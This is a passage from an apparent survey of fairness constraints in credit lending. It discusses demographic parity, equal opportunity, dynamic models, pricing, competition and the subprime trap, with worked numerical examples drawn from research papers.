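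Equal opportunity carries the same risk when A is small, but it usually requires a lower approval rate for A than demographic parity does, because a group with fewer repayers needs fewer approvals to reach the same share of them. Liu and colleagues compare the two criteria when the groups' score distributions have the same shape, A's is shifted down, and repayment probability rises linearly with the score. If approving everyone in A who scores above the group's average would benefit A, there are population shares for which demographic parity harms A while equal opportunity helps it. Whenever demographic parity helps A in this setting, equal opportunity does too.

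The ranking doesn't hold in general, and equal opportunity can instead lead to too little lending. This happens when the lender approves A less often than B but already reaches a larger share of A's repayers. It then meets the constraint by refusing some of A's repayers. Ben-Porat and colleagues' example in the previous section, where one group consists of certain repayers and certain defaulters, is one such case. Demographic parity never lowers the approval rate of a group that the lender would otherwise approve less often.

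### A test on credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, who made up 18% and 82% of the simulated population. A repaid loan added 75 points to a borrower's score and a default took away 150, so a loan raised the expected score of anyone with more than a 2/3 chance of repaying. One simulated bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, and another lost ten times as much. They broke even on borrowers with repayment probabilities of 0.8 and about 0.91.

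With the 4-to-1 bank, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, which is active harm. Equal opportunity changed their scores about as much as lending with no constraint did. With the 10-to-1 bank, neither criterion did active harm. This bank is stricter and lends to fewer white borrowers, so it can match the two groups' approval rates at a level low enough to avoid harming Black borrowers.

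The result depends on the broad definition of default in these data, which greatly overstates the risk of a single new loan. If the simulation had used the risk of a single loan, many more borrowers would have had more than a 2/3 chance of repaying, and demographic parity would have had to raise approvals much further before it hurt any group on average. The simulation shows that active harm is possible with realistic score distributions, but it is weak evidence about how often real loans cause it.

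If the lender underestimates A's scores, it lends too little to A with or without a constraint. Its lending rate without a constraint is then further to the left on A's true curve, so a constraint has more room to help and is less likely to overshoot.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could instead cap the profit the lender has to give up, and raise A's average score as far as the cap allows. The best policy is to approve A's applicants, safest first, until A's average score peaks or the lender's lost profit reaches the cap, and to keep B's approvals unchanged. In the worked example, with default at −2, a cap of 5 units allows 20 middle-band loans and raises A's welfare from 14 to 19. A cap of 7.5 reaches the peak, giving the same loans as the worst-off-first rule in the previous section. But the regulator needs to know how much borrowers gain and lose, which approval criteria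 don't require.

### The priorities implied by a lender's choices

A regulator who maximises A's average score explicitly gives A priority. An ordinary lender's choices also favour some people's gains over others', and Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, work out the priorities those choices imply. They consider a planner who can make the same number of loans as the lender and maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, and ask which weights would lead the planner to choose the same borrowers.

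The planner gives loans to the people for whom weight times gain is highest. To match the lender, this product must rise with the lender's score and be equal for people with equal scores. The weight on each person therefore has to be

w = f(score) · k / (gain from the loan),

where f is any increasing function and k is a positive constant. Suppose two applicants have the same score, but the loan would add 2 units to the poorer one's utility and 0.5 to the richer one's. A lender that goes by the score is indifferent between them. A planner would be indifferent only if they counted each unit of the richer person's welfare four times as heavily. If credit does more good for poorer people, a lender that ignores income in this way implicitly favours the rich.

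A fairness constraint shifts these weights between groups. In the worked example, with default worth −2, the unconstrained lender's choices are consistent with equal weights. Under demographic parity, the lender approves A's middle band and refuses some of B's top band. A planner would choose this only if they weighted A's welfare at least 2.8 times as heavily as B's, as in the fixed-budget case in the previous section. The same bound applies to equal opportunity, which leads to the same kind of exchange. If default is worth −4, the middle-band loans have a negative expected value, and no positive weight can justify them.

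The method recovers the order in which a planner would choose people, and sometimes a bound such as 2.8, but it cannot recover anyone's exact weight because f can be any increasing function.

### When a stricter constraint hurts both groups

The harm that Liu and colleagues describe comes from loans that people can't repay. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2020) shows that a stricter constraint can hurt both groups even when every loan is good for the borrower. The paper measures a group's welfare by the share of its members that the lender approves. The lender uses a support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary between likely repayers and likely defaulters, with a penalty for each person who falls on the wrong side of it or too close to it. The constraint limits how strongly group membership can be associated with a person's position relative to the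 boundary. The limit is set by a tolerance, ε, and a smaller ε means a stricter rule.

As the fairness tolerance ε shrinks, the decision boundary moves gradually, but an applicant's outcome changes only when the boundary crosses them. Hu and Chen prove that the solution changes linearly between breakpoints. Between breakpoints, measured fairness improves but every applicant gets the same decision as before. At a breakpoint, the boundary typically crosses one applicant. If that applicant goes from approved to refused, their group loses a loan and the other group gains nothing. The lender also does worse, since a stricter rule can only narrow its options.

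Hu and Chen conclude that a regulator who always prefers the smaller ε, meaning the stricter fairness rule, will violate the Pareto principle. Under that principle, a planner should rank one option at least as high as another if everyone is at least as well off under the first. Here the regulator would choose the stricter rule even though it leaves one group and the lender worse off and nobody better off.

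Both groups lose in the following small example. A lender scores each of eight applicants by their income points plus θ times their credit-history points. It chooses θ and a single cutoff for everyone. As before, it earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default.

| Applicant | Income points | History points | Outcome if approved | Number in A | Number in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, good history | −1 | 2 | Repays | 1 | 2 |
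| High income, average history | 3 | 0 | Repays | 1 | 2 |
| Middling income, poor history | 1 | −2 | Defaults | 2 | 0 |

When θ is 1, the three types score 1, 3 and −1. The lender sets its cutoff at 0, approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default, and earns 6. It approves two of the four people in A and all four in B. Average income is the same in both groups, but average history is 1.5 points lower in A, so the gap between the groups' average scores is 1.5θ.

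Suppose a rule limits this gap to ε. The lender has to reduce θ as ε falls, but nobody's outcome changes until ε falls below 0.75. At that point θ is less than 0.5, and the two defaulters score higher than the three low-income repayers. The lender can't approve the three repayers without also approving the defaulters. Approving all five would gain 3 and lose 8, so it refuses them all. Approvals fall from two to one in A and from four to two in B, and profit falls from 6 to 3. The rule narrows the gap in average scores and also halves the gap in approval rates, from 50 points to 25.

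Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that equalising welfare never hurts the disadvantaged group when each loan benefits the borrower. But they assumed that the bank could choose borrowers separately in each group. In the case considered here, the bank must use a single formula for both groups, and the constraint makes that formula worse at identifying borrowers who will repay.

Hu and Chen found similar losses in the Adult dataset, US census records often used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Stricter rules usually led to more positive decisions for women and fewer for men, but neither trend was smooth. A tolerance of about 0.045 gave better results for both groups than one of about 0.015. They also show that computing welfare for every tolerance takes about as much work as training the model once, so a lender could check for such losses before choosing one.

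The data concern income rather than loans, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in credit. Hu and Chen also accept that someone might object to a gap between groups in itself and choose to narrow it even if that makes both groups worse off.

### Repeated lending

A single-round model leaves out what happens when borrowers apply again. Suppose that, in the worked example, everyone who repays moves up one score band and everyone who defaults moves down one. If default is valued at −4, demographic parity cuts A's welfare from 10 to 2.5 in the first round. On average, 22.5 of the 30 middle-band borrowers repay and join the top band, which then has 40.5 people instead of the 18 it would have had without the constraint. If the regulator lifts the constraint after one round, A's welfare in the second round is 20.25, compared with 9 if there had never been a constraint. Over both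 rounds, A gets 22.75 with the constraint and 19 without it. Group B loses 4.5 over the same two rounds.

The reversal depends on the strong assumption that repaying one loan makes a person more likely to repay the next. Most models of repeated lending share this assumption, and it might be true if the loan paid for training or a business. If repayment only reveals how reliable the person already was, an extra loan can help the lender sort applicants but doesn't make the group any more creditworthy.

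Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, follow two groups over many rounds. They describe the repayment probabilities in each group with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that depends on its mean, μ, and a shape parameter. Only the mean changes over time. If the lender approves a share a of the group, and those people have an average repayment probability of m, the next mean is

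μ′ = β·a·m + ν·(1 − a).

Here ν is the low level towards which people without credit drift, and β is slightly below 1 so that default counts more than repayment.

If the lender never changes its threshold, each group settles at a level that depends on the threshold and not on where the group started, so two groups with the same threshold end up equal. They can end up unequal when the lender plans ahead and treats each group separately. In Williams and Kolter's example, ν is 0.2, β is 0.99, the interest rate is 25%, and the lender values profit in the next round at 60% of profit now. The lender will lend to a group at a loss for a while if the group will improve enough to make up for it. It does this for a group with a starting mean of at least 0.76, whose mean then rises to 0.976. It gives up on a group that starts lower, whose mean settles at 0.617.

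Williams and Kolter prove that this can't happen if the lender has to satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity, or a rule that gives both groups the same threshold. Under each rule, the group with the lower mean gets a threshold no higher than the other group's. As long as the interest rate is below a very high limit (395% in the example), the lender's thresholds stay above the level that would be best for the groups, so a lower threshold leads to a higher final mean. The group that is behind is therefore moving toward a final mean at least as high as the other group's. The two means must meet, and from then on the groups have the same thresholds. The proof treats the paths of the means as continuous, but the model uses discrete time steps, so one mean could jump past the other.

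Groups can become equal without doing well, as they would if a lender refused everyone. Williams and Kolter simulated Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers using the same 2003 credit scores as Liu and colleagues, with a 21% interest rate. Without a constraint, white borrowers became much better off and Black borrowers stagnated. Equal opportunity made both groups better off. Demographic parity hurt white borrowers at first but eventually left both groups better off than white borrowers had been at the start. A common threshold also made the groups equal, but both were worse off than under any other policy.

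Convergence also depends on how well the lender can rank applicants. If its ranking is partly random, but equally so in both groups, the groups still converge. Williams and Kolter show that if the lender ranks one group less accurately, the groups never converge, except in special cases such as when it refuses everyone. Liu and colleagues consider a different error, where the lender rates everyone in a group too low but can still tell who is safer.

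### Changing the penalty for late payment

In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, written with Anette Hosoi, Zhang (2024) studies ways to help borrowers other than changing the approval rule. In the model, a borrower's repayment probability rises by k after an on-time payment and falls by c·k after a late one, so c measures how harsh the penalty is. Refused applicants' probabilities don't change. The lender uses the same threshold for everyone, as US anti-discrimination law generally requires.

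Zhang argues that if the advantaged group has more people above every level of repayment probability, no common threshold can narrow the gap between the two groups' averages. The reason is that the advantaged group has more borrowers, and they are more likely to pay on time. But the result fails when the threshold is so low that borrowers expect to lose from their loans. Suppose c = 2, and everyone in the advantaged group has a repayment probability of 0.55, while everyone in the other group has 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, only the advantaged group gets loans, its average falls, and the gap narrows. A regulator can therefore narrow the gap with the threshold alone, but only by making the advantaged group worse off.

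In the long run, each group also splits in two. Some members become certain to repay, while the others fall below the threshold and stay there, because the model includes no way for them to move back above it.

Zhang then compares three policies: changing only the threshold, reducing the penalty c for everyone, and reducing c by twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. The best choice depends on how much the regulator cares about the gap relative to overall gains. Regulators who cared mostly about overall gains were often better off targeting the disadvantaged group, because lowering the penalty helped that group most. Those who cared mostly about the gap often did best by changing the threshold, because this can also narrow the gap by making the advantaged group worse off.

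For a more realistic test, Zhang estimated the risk of late payment for Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts in 2021 and simulated 20 rounds. When a late payment hurt a borrower less than an on-time payment helped, nearly everyone ended up certain to repay and the choice of policy hardly mattered. Otherwise, if c could be reduced a lot, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone. The risk estimates are rough because they use only four features of each loan and count a single late payment as failure. A regulator could reduce c by limiting how far a credit score falls after one late payment, or by letting more borrowers pause payments in a crisis.

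A smaller penalty for default can also make a harmful fairness constraint helpful. In the worked example, demographic parity hurts group A when default is valued at −4 but helps it when default is valued at −2.

### A lending simulator

The July 2026 experiments in *Simulating Eutopia* also model the decision to apply for a loan. The simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on the Adult dataset, and the men start with $13,200 more wealth on average. All loans carry 18% interest, and a borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan. Default probabilities range from 5% to 25% and have the same distribution for men and women. People apply more often if their group is wealthier than average or has recently been approved more often.

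Approving everyone in this simulator satisfied demographic parity, equal opportunity and unawareness, but men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's. Men started out richer, so they applied more often, got more loans, and became richer still.

The main experiments trained lenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and learns from the rewards. One version accounted for how its decisions would change who applied later. The other ignored this, and in five of six settings it ended up approving nearly everyone. The table shows averages over ten runs for the first version.

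| What the lender was rewarded for, besides profit | Profit, compared with profit-only lender | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | $1.18 million | 4.67 |
| Small gap in approval of creditworthy applicants | 99% | $1.09 million | 3.98 |
| High approval in the group with the lower rate | 90% | $0.21 million | 1.23 |
| Small gap in wealth (fixed weight) | 65% | $0.05 million | 1.05 |
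| Small gap in wealth (adjustable weight) | 17% | $0.07 million | 1.06 |
| High wealth in the poorer group | 17% | $3.08 million, women ahead | 0.10 |

Rewarding the lender for approving creditworthy men and women at equal rates, a form of equal opportunity, had almost no lasting effect. The lender soon met the target, and the program then reduced the weight on it until the lender was only maximising profit. Men ended up filing four times as many applications and getting four times as many loans per person as women. In each episode of the simulation, the share of women who got a loan fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8%, while the share of men rose. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. Rewarding the lender for a small wealth gap instead kept the gap close to zero, and nearly everyone got a loan at some point.

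It is unclear how much profit the lender gave up to achieve this success. The loss was about a third of its profit if the weight on the wealth gap stayed fixed, but more than four-fifths if the program adjusted the weight as it did for the other goals. The gap in the third row is also an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of $1.3 million, and either group could end up ahead.

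Borrowers in the simulator lose nothing by defaulting, so it can't show harm from lending too much. This may not matter much, because even the riskiest borrowers repay 75% of the time. A loan therefore helps them on average unless they lose more than three times as much by defaulting as they gain by repaying, a loss of about half the loan amount. But the gap between men and women depends on the assumed link between a group's wealth and its applications. Without that link, the equal-opportunity lender might have looked much better.

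### Why one-step and long-run results differ

Liu and colleagues find that demographic parity can hurt a disadvantaged group, while Williams and Kolter find that it eventually helps everyone. The findings differ partly because the models cover different numbers of lending rounds and partly because they make different assumptions about how bad default is for a borrower compared with being refused a loan.

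| Model | Harm of default divided by benefit of repaying | Repayment probability above which a loan helps |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (credit-score test) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Williams and Kolter (main example) | about 0.25 | about 0.2 |
| Zhang | c | c / (1 + c) |
| *Simulating Eutopia* | 0 | 0 |

The second row follows from the formula for the next mean, which counts a borrower who repays as 0.99, one who defaults as 0, and someone who is refused as 0.2. Repaying is therefore 0.79 better than being refused, and defaulting is only 0.2 worse. With these values, even a bottom-band loan in the worked example would help the borrower on average, and demographic parity couldn't hurt group A in the first round. Williams and Kolter's assumptions are more realistic if refusal does lasting damage, while those of Liu and colleagues are more realistic if default tends to lead to eviction or years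 of bad credit.

Time does matter in two other ways. Early losses can lead to later gains if borrowers who repay become safer, as in the two-round example. If one group applies more often, groups can also diverge under a rule that treats applicants equally in every round, because equal opportunity does not cover people who have stopped applying. This happened in *Simulating Eutopia*.

### What a fixed price leaves out

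In all these models, the lender can only approve or reject an applicant. In practice, a lender can also charge risky borrowers more. The lender loses money on A's middle band at 25% interest but would break even at 33.3%, because the interest from three repaid loans would cover one default. A lender that could set its own interest rates might therefore lend to these people even without a fairness constraint, though each one who repaid would pay $83 more.

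With a fixed interest rate, the lender also bears the whole cost of a constraint. If it passed that cost on through a higher rate, everyone who still had a loan would help pay for the extra approvals, and some people might put less effort into qualifying. Borrowers' gains can be very sensitive to the rate. In *Simulating Eutopia*, borrowers earn 35% on the money they borrow and pay 18% in interest, so raising the rate to 23% would cut the gain from every repaid loan by 29%.

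## Theory with competing lenders and changing interest rates

A lender with competitors can't keep absorbing the cost of a fairness constraint. If its loans earn more than they cost, a rival can win its borrowers by charging slightly less, and this undercutting continues until loans only break even. Lenders then have no profit left to cover the cost of the constraint, so pass-through, the share of a cost that customers pay through higher prices, is 100%.

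A lender can avoid this only if its profit margin is large enough. The simulated lender in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) could lend fairly at a profit when it charged 20% interest and lost half the loan on each default. According to the paper, market competition or usury laws, which cap interest rates, may rule out those terms.

### Who pays when lenders earn no profit

Suppose that the lenders in the worked example can raise money at no cost and recover nothing after a default. To break even on a loan with repayment probability p, they must charge a rate r such that

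p(1 + r) = 1, or r = 1/p − 1.

The top band then pays 11.1% instead of 25%. The middle band would have to pay 33.3% and the bottom band 100%. Suppose the law also caps interest at 30%. Without a fairness constraint, lenders still approve only the top band, 20 people in A and 60 in B.

Now suppose every lender must satisfy demographic parity, so it has to match each loan in B with a loan in A. A top-band borrower from B and a middle-band borrower from A have an average repayment probability of 0.825, so a lender breaks even on the pair at an interest rate of 21.2%. If the borrower from A comes from the bottom band, the break-even rate is 42.9%, which is above the cap. Lenders therefore stop once they have lent to everyone in A's middle band, with 50 approvals in each group, the same number as with a fixed rate.

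Lenders that charge all 100 borrowers the same interest rate are pooling them, so safer borrowers pay part of the cost of riskier ones. On average, 85.5 of the 100 repay, so the break-even rate is 1/0.855 − 1, or 17.0%. The last column of the table shows what happens if lenders can instead charge the middle band the maximum rate of 30%.

| Borrowers | In A | In B | No constraint | Parity, one price | Parity, middle band pays 30% |
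|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band, keep their loans | 20 | 50 | 11.1% | 17.0% | 12.3% |
| Middle band, gain access | 30 | 0 | No loan | 17.0% | 30% |
| Top band, lose their loans | 0 | 10 | 11.1% | No loan | No loan |

With a single interest rate, each of the 70 people who would have had a loan anyway pays $58 more in interest on a $1,000 loan. Twenty of them are in group A, which the rule is supposed to help.

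Suppose a unit of borrower utility is worth $250, the same as a unit of profit. A repaid loan is worth 1 unit to the borrower at 25% interest, so at a rate r it is worth 2 − 4r. A default is still worth −2. Group A then gains 10.5 units overall, because its middle band gains 14.7 from new loans and its top band loses 4.2 through the higher rate. Group B loses 22.5 units, 12 from the ten lost loans and the rest from the higher rate. B lost only 7 when the rate was fixed at 25% and the lender bore the cost.

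Competition can break up this pool. A rival could lend at 11.1% to A's 20 top-band borrowers and to 20 of B's, which would also satisfy demographic parity. The other 30 borrowers in B would then have to share a pool with A's middle band at 21.2%. They would pay the whole cost of the rule, while the 20 B borrowers with the same score would pay nothing extra. A single price of 17.0% lasts only if a regulator requires it or if borrowers rarely switch lenders.

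### From approval gaps to price gaps

Without the cap, lenders would offer everyone a loan at an interest rate that matched their risk. Both groups would have an approval rate of 100%, so demographic parity and equal opportunity would hold automatically. The groups would still differ in the interest rates they were offered, which would average 62.2% in A and 26.7% in B.

A bottom-band borrower who took a loan at 100% interest and repaid it would end up worse off, because the interest would cost $1,000 and the loan is worth only $500 to them before interest. If these borrowers decline and the middle band accepts, 50% of A and 90% of B get loans. But the middle band has little reason to accept, because at 33.3% interest their expected gain from repaying equals their expected harm from default.

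Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, define separate criteria for these gaps. Price parity requires both groups to face the same distribution of prices, or at least the same average. Access parity requires the same share of each group to take up the product, so it counts people who decline an expensive offer as lacking access. A third criterion requires the same price for people with the same characteristics, regardless of group. The uncapped market in the example satisfies only the third, which Kallus and Zhou consider more relevant to lending than equal average prices.

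Kallus and Zhou distinguish risk-based pricing, which depends on what a customer is likely to cost, from value-based pricing, which depends on what the customer is willing to pay. Value-based pricing can help poorer customers, because they are often more sensitive to price and a seller may earn more by offering them a discount. They tested this with data from an experiment by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, in which a microcredit lender set interest rates at random for repeat borrowers. Compared with the best single rate, personalised rates raised the lender's estimated revenue and led more women and low-income people to borrow. People with higher incomes borrowed less, because their rates went up.

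These are estimates, since nobody offered the personalised rates to real borrowers. They cover only revenue and borrowing, so they don't show whether the extra loans left anyone better off. Competition would also limit the method, because a lender that charges some customers more than their risk justifies can lose them to a rival.

### When a higher rate lowers repayment

So far, each borrower's repayment probability has stayed the same at every interest rate. A higher rate means larger payments, though, and some people may default because of them. Suppose the repayment probability is a − 0.2r, where a is the probability at zero interest. A rise of ten percentage points in the rate then lowers it by two points. The break-even condition becomes

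(a − 0.2r)(1 + r) = 1.

Take a borrower with a = 0.80. If the rate had no effect on repayment, the lender would charge 25%. But at 25% the repayment probability is only 0.75, so the lender needs 33.3% to break even. At 33.3% the probability falls to 0.733, so the lender needs 36.4%. The rate converges to a fixed point of 38.2%, where the repayment probability is 0.724 and the lender breaks even without raising the rate further.

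For riskier borrowers there may be no fixed point, as when a = 0.69. The lender's expected return is then highest at a rate of 122.5%, where it gets back 99 cents for each dollar it lends. Any higher rate causes so many more defaults that the lender gets back less. If repayment didn't depend on the rate, 44.9% would be enough to cover the risk. Because it does, nobody with a below about 0.694 can get a loan at any interest rate.

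This changes the worked example in two ways. First, pass-through raises the top band's interest rate by more. If 0.9 and 0.75 are the bands' repayment probabilities at zero interest, the top band pays 14.9% without a constraint and 23.9% in the pool that demographic parity creates, an increase of nine percentage points instead of six. Second, approval gaps return even without an interest cap, because lenders refuse the bottom band at any interest rate. They approve 50% of A and 90% of B, so demographic parity has an effect again.

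Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss made the classic argument for this kind of limit in a 1981 paper on credit rationing, in which lenders turn away people who would pay a higher rate. They argued that raising the rate can reduce a lender's return for two reasons. It drives away safer borrowers first, leaving a riskier group (adverse selection), and it leads borrowers to choose riskier projects because they need a larger payoff (moral hazard). In their theory, a lender may lend to one of two applicants who look identical and refuse the other, and may shut out a whole category of borrowers from whom it can't earn enough at any rate.

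Adverse selection also threatens a pool that a fairness rule has created. Suppose half of the 70 top-band borrowers paying 17.0% left for a lender that the rule didn't cover. The remaining borrowers would have to pay 20.4%, which would encourage more safe borrowers to leave. If all 70 left, the rate would have to rise to 33.3%, above the 30% cap, and lending to the middle band would end. A rule that covers every lender is less vulnerable than one that covers only some, such as banks, because safe borrowers leave only if they have a cheaper alternative or the loan is no longer worth having. The blog post *fair lending and discrimination* (2023) therefore goes too far in arguing that a lender charging everyone one price would keep raising it until nobody borrowed. In the example, a loan at 17.0% is still worth about $250 to safe borrowers.

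The evidence on whether higher rates cause more defaults is mixed. Kallus and Zhou cite a subprime lender's pricing experiment that found no effect and an experiment by Karlan and Zinman that found some. Andreas Fuster and colleagues assume an effect in their model of the US mortgage market. The example also keeps the cost of funds at zero, but a rule covering the whole market could change the return that savers demand.

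### How much lenders spend on accuracy

A fairness constraint can also change how hard lenders try to predict repayment. Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to make them try harder. *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Fu, Aseri and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion when comparing equal opportunity with equal treatment, which requires the same approval threshold for both groups.

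In the model, a single lender faces a regular group and a protected group of equal size. Each contains good applicants, who would repay, and bad ones, who wouldn't. The lender chooses how much effort, s, to put into its scoring model. Good applicants' scores are spread evenly between γs and 1, and bad applicants' scores between 0 and 1 − γs. At zero effort the scores contain no information about who would repay, and more effort separates good applicants from bad ones. γ measures how quickly effort separates them, and it is lower for the protected group.

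Suppose γ is 1 for the regular group and 0.6 for the protected group, and the lender chooses s = 0.4. Under equal treatment it sets the threshold at 0.6, just high enough to refuse every bad applicant in the regular group. It approves 66.7% of good applicants in the regular group and 52.6% in the protected group. If it kept the same effort under equal opportunity, it would lower the protected group's threshold until it approved 66.7% of good applicants there too.

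But effort is now worth less to the lender, because any improvement that lets it approve more good applicants in the regular group also obliges it to approve more people in the protected group, where it is worse at telling good applicants from bad. The lender therefore puts in less effort, becomes less sure about everyone and approves fewer people. The table applies Fu and colleagues' formulas to two cases. In each, I set the cost of effort so that the lender chooses an effort level of 0.4 under equal treatment. The first column compares the lender's loss from approving all the protected group's bad applicants with its gain from approving all the good ones.

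| Loss divided by gain | Effort under equal opportunity | Good applicants approved in the protected group, equal treatment | Good applicants approved in each group, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 52.6% | 24.0% |

In the riskier market, equal opportunity leaves both groups worse off. Fu and colleagues prove that it always reduces effort and profit, as well as approvals of good applicants in the regular group. It reduces approvals of good applicants in the protected group only when lending to that group is risky enough. A larger share of the protected group's approved applicants also turns out to be bad.

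The result depends on the lender predicting repayment less accurately for the protected group. Fu and colleagues found such a gap in 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, where their best model was right 73.4% of the time for men and 64.8% for women. They show that equal opportunity also reduces effort when the groups have equal default rates or different sizes, and when approving more people improves the lender's data for the next round.

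A more important assumption is that the lender buys accuracy for both groups at once. If it could buy better data on the protected group alone, Hardt and colleagues' argument would be somewhat stronger. In the riskier example, with s at 0.4, a small improvement in the protected group's γ is worth about 15% more to the lender under equal opportunity than under equal treatment. The model also has only one lender and a fixed price. A lender with competitors might invest in accuracy whichever fairness rule applied, to avoid being left with the applicants its rivals had refused.

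### Fair lenders in an unfair market

Applicants refused by one lender can try another, so a group's welfare depends on how lenders' decisions overlap. *Fairness under Competition*, by Ronen Gradwohl, Eilam Shapira and Moshe Tennenholtz, shows that a market can violate equal opportunity even when every lender complies.

Suppose each of two lenders refuses 20% of the people in each group who would repay. For one group they use their own separate data, and their mistakes are unrelated, so only 4% of repayers are refused twice. For the other group, neither lender has much data, so both buy the same score from an outside company. They then refuse the same people, and 20% of that group's repayers can't borrow anywhere. Each lender treats the groups equally, but the market has a gap of 16 percentage points. The general formula for the gap is

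σ₁σ₂ · |ρ₀ − ρ₁|,

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ measure how strongly the lenders' decisions about repayers are correlated in each group. If a lender refuses a share β of repayers, its σ is the square root of β(1 − β), which is 0.4 in this example. The gap can't exceed the lower of the two lenders' refusal rates among repayers, so more accurate lenders can do less damage of this kind.

A similar gap appears if both lenders serve all of one group but only one of them serves the other group. Making a lender fairer can then do harm. Suppose lender 1 serves both groups and makes mistakes only in group 1, while lender 2 serves only group 1 and makes no mistakes. Every repayer gets an offer from at least one lender. If a rule makes lender 1 equalise its error rates across the two groups, the most accurate way to comply may be to start refusing repayers in group 0. They have no other lender, so they lose their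 loans, and nobody in group 1 gains one.

A wider gap doesn't always mean that someone is worse off. In another example, both lenders refuse the same 10% of repayers in group 0. Each refuses 20% of repayers in group 1, but only 10% are refused by both, so the market is fair. To comply with equal opportunity, each lender then approves a random half of the group 1 repayers it used to refuse. If the lenders choose independently, only 2.5% of group 1's repayers are still refused by both. The market now has a gap of 7.5 points, but no repayer has lost an offer and some have gained one.

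Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often fairness adjustments widen the market gap, using about 890,000 loans from the platform Lending Club. The public data don't record race or sex, so the researchers compared people with and without a mortgage. When they trained each lender on 300 loans, the adjustments usually widened the market gap. With 100,000 loans, the gap widened in 16–30% of runs where two lenders competed for the same borrowers, and in none where the second lender served only mortgage holders. The changes can be small. In one run that the paper highlights, the market gap rose from 0.02% to 0.44%, while one lender's own gap fell from 3.4% to 1.0%.

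In the main model, two offers are worth the same as one, which leaves out how competing offers can lower the interest rate. An extension makes two offers worth k times as much as one, which multiplies the gap between groups by |k − 2|. The gap disappears when k is 2, and above 2 the group with more correlated decisions is better off because its approved members usually have two offers. Whether shared scores hurt a group therefore depends on how much a second offer is worth, which a model without interest rates can't determine.

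### The subprime trap

Competition can also fail because one lender never learns that a group is safe. Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, model a mainstream bank with a low interest rate and a subprime bank with a higher one. In the model, both banks know that two racial groups are equally profitable on average. They must estimate how much each group's returns vary, and they overestimate the variation for the minority group because they have less credit history for it.

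This matters because each bank has a Value-at-Risk limit, which allows it to lend only if the chance of losing more than a set amount is below, say, 5%. Suppose that lending to a group returns 1 on average, the loss limit is 4, and returns follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the returns must then be at most (4 + 1)/1.645, or 3.04. If the true standard deviation is 2.5 but the bank believes it is 3.2, the bank refuses a group that it would lend to if it knew the true value.

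The subprime bank charges a premium, so it earns more when loans go well. If the premium raises its average return to 1.5, it can tolerate a standard deviation of 3.34, so it lends. The mainstream bank sees no repayments from the minority group, so it never corrects its estimate. The subprime bank therefore has no competitor for these borrowers and charges the highest rate they will accept. Minority borrowers keep paying more although they are just as creditworthy as majority borrowers.

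In this model, demographic parity would hurt majority borrowers without helping minority borrowers. The mainstream bank can't serve both groups without breaking its risk limit, so it could comply only by refusing both, and majority borrowers would lose their cheap loans. Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose that a regulator temporarily cover part of the mainstream bank's possible losses. In the one-group example, a guarantee worth 0.26 would be enough to start with. As the bank saw more repayments, its estimate would fall towards 2.5. They prove that the guarantee could end in a finite time, after which competition removes the subprime bank's premium.

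The claim that the subprime bank can tolerate more risk is less well supported than the rest of the argument. In the threshold formula, the premium raises average returns without changing their spread. That is plausible for a large pool of loans, where extra interest from people who repay offsets defaults. But the paper's payoff formula applies the premium only when a group's total return is positive, so a higher rate doesn't reduce the chance of a large loss on that group. The trap can still arise because the mainstream bank already carries the majority group's risk, but it requires narrower conditions.

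The trap also weakens if the mainstream bank can experiment by making a few loans to minority applicants. In a later version, Bouyamourn and Tolbert let it lend to minority applicants with complete credit files. Those applicants escape the trap, but minority applicants with incomplete files remain in it. Bouyamourn and Tolbert also show that competition among many banks lowers the premium but doesn't eliminate it.

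The later version includes data on 431,551 US mortgage applications from 2024. Lenders rejected 26.1% of Black applicants with complete data and 9.8% of white ones. When income was missing, they rejected 57.6% of Black applicants and 23.1% of white ones. The gap was larger when income was missing, as the theory predicts, but income was missing for only 2.3% of Black applicants, so missing income can't explain most of the difference in rejections. The comparison also doesn't adjust for credit scores, so it is a reason to investigate the theory but doesn't test it.

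### Taxing lenders whose customers don't match the population

A regulator could let lenders set their own prices but tax those that lend less to some groups than to others. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) simulate this with five competing lenders and 1,000 consumers with high, middle or low incomes. Each lender sets a price for each income group, and consumers choose a lender or stay out of the market. Low-income consumers cost the most to serve because they are more likely to default. A lender pays a higher tax on its profit the more its share of customers differs between income groups.

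Thibodeau and colleagues prove that if each of n lenders keeps this difference below ε, the difference between groups in the share of people who don't borrow is at most nε. With five lenders, a limit of 5 points per lender guarantees only that the market gap is below 25 points. Unlike in *Fairness under Competition*, perfectly fair lenders produce a perfectly fair market, because each consumer chooses one lender and the lenders' shares add up. In the other model, the same person can receive several offers.

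The simulation compares an untaxed market with two taxed ones. One has a simple tax whose rate falls steadily as a lender becomes fairer, and the other has a tax designed by a reinforcement-learning program. The simulation also includes a cartel, in which the lenders set prices together. It measures profit as a fraction of what the cartel earns, and fairness is highest when all three income groups stay out of the market equally often.

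| Market | Lenders' profit | Fairness | Share who don't borrow | "Welfare" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
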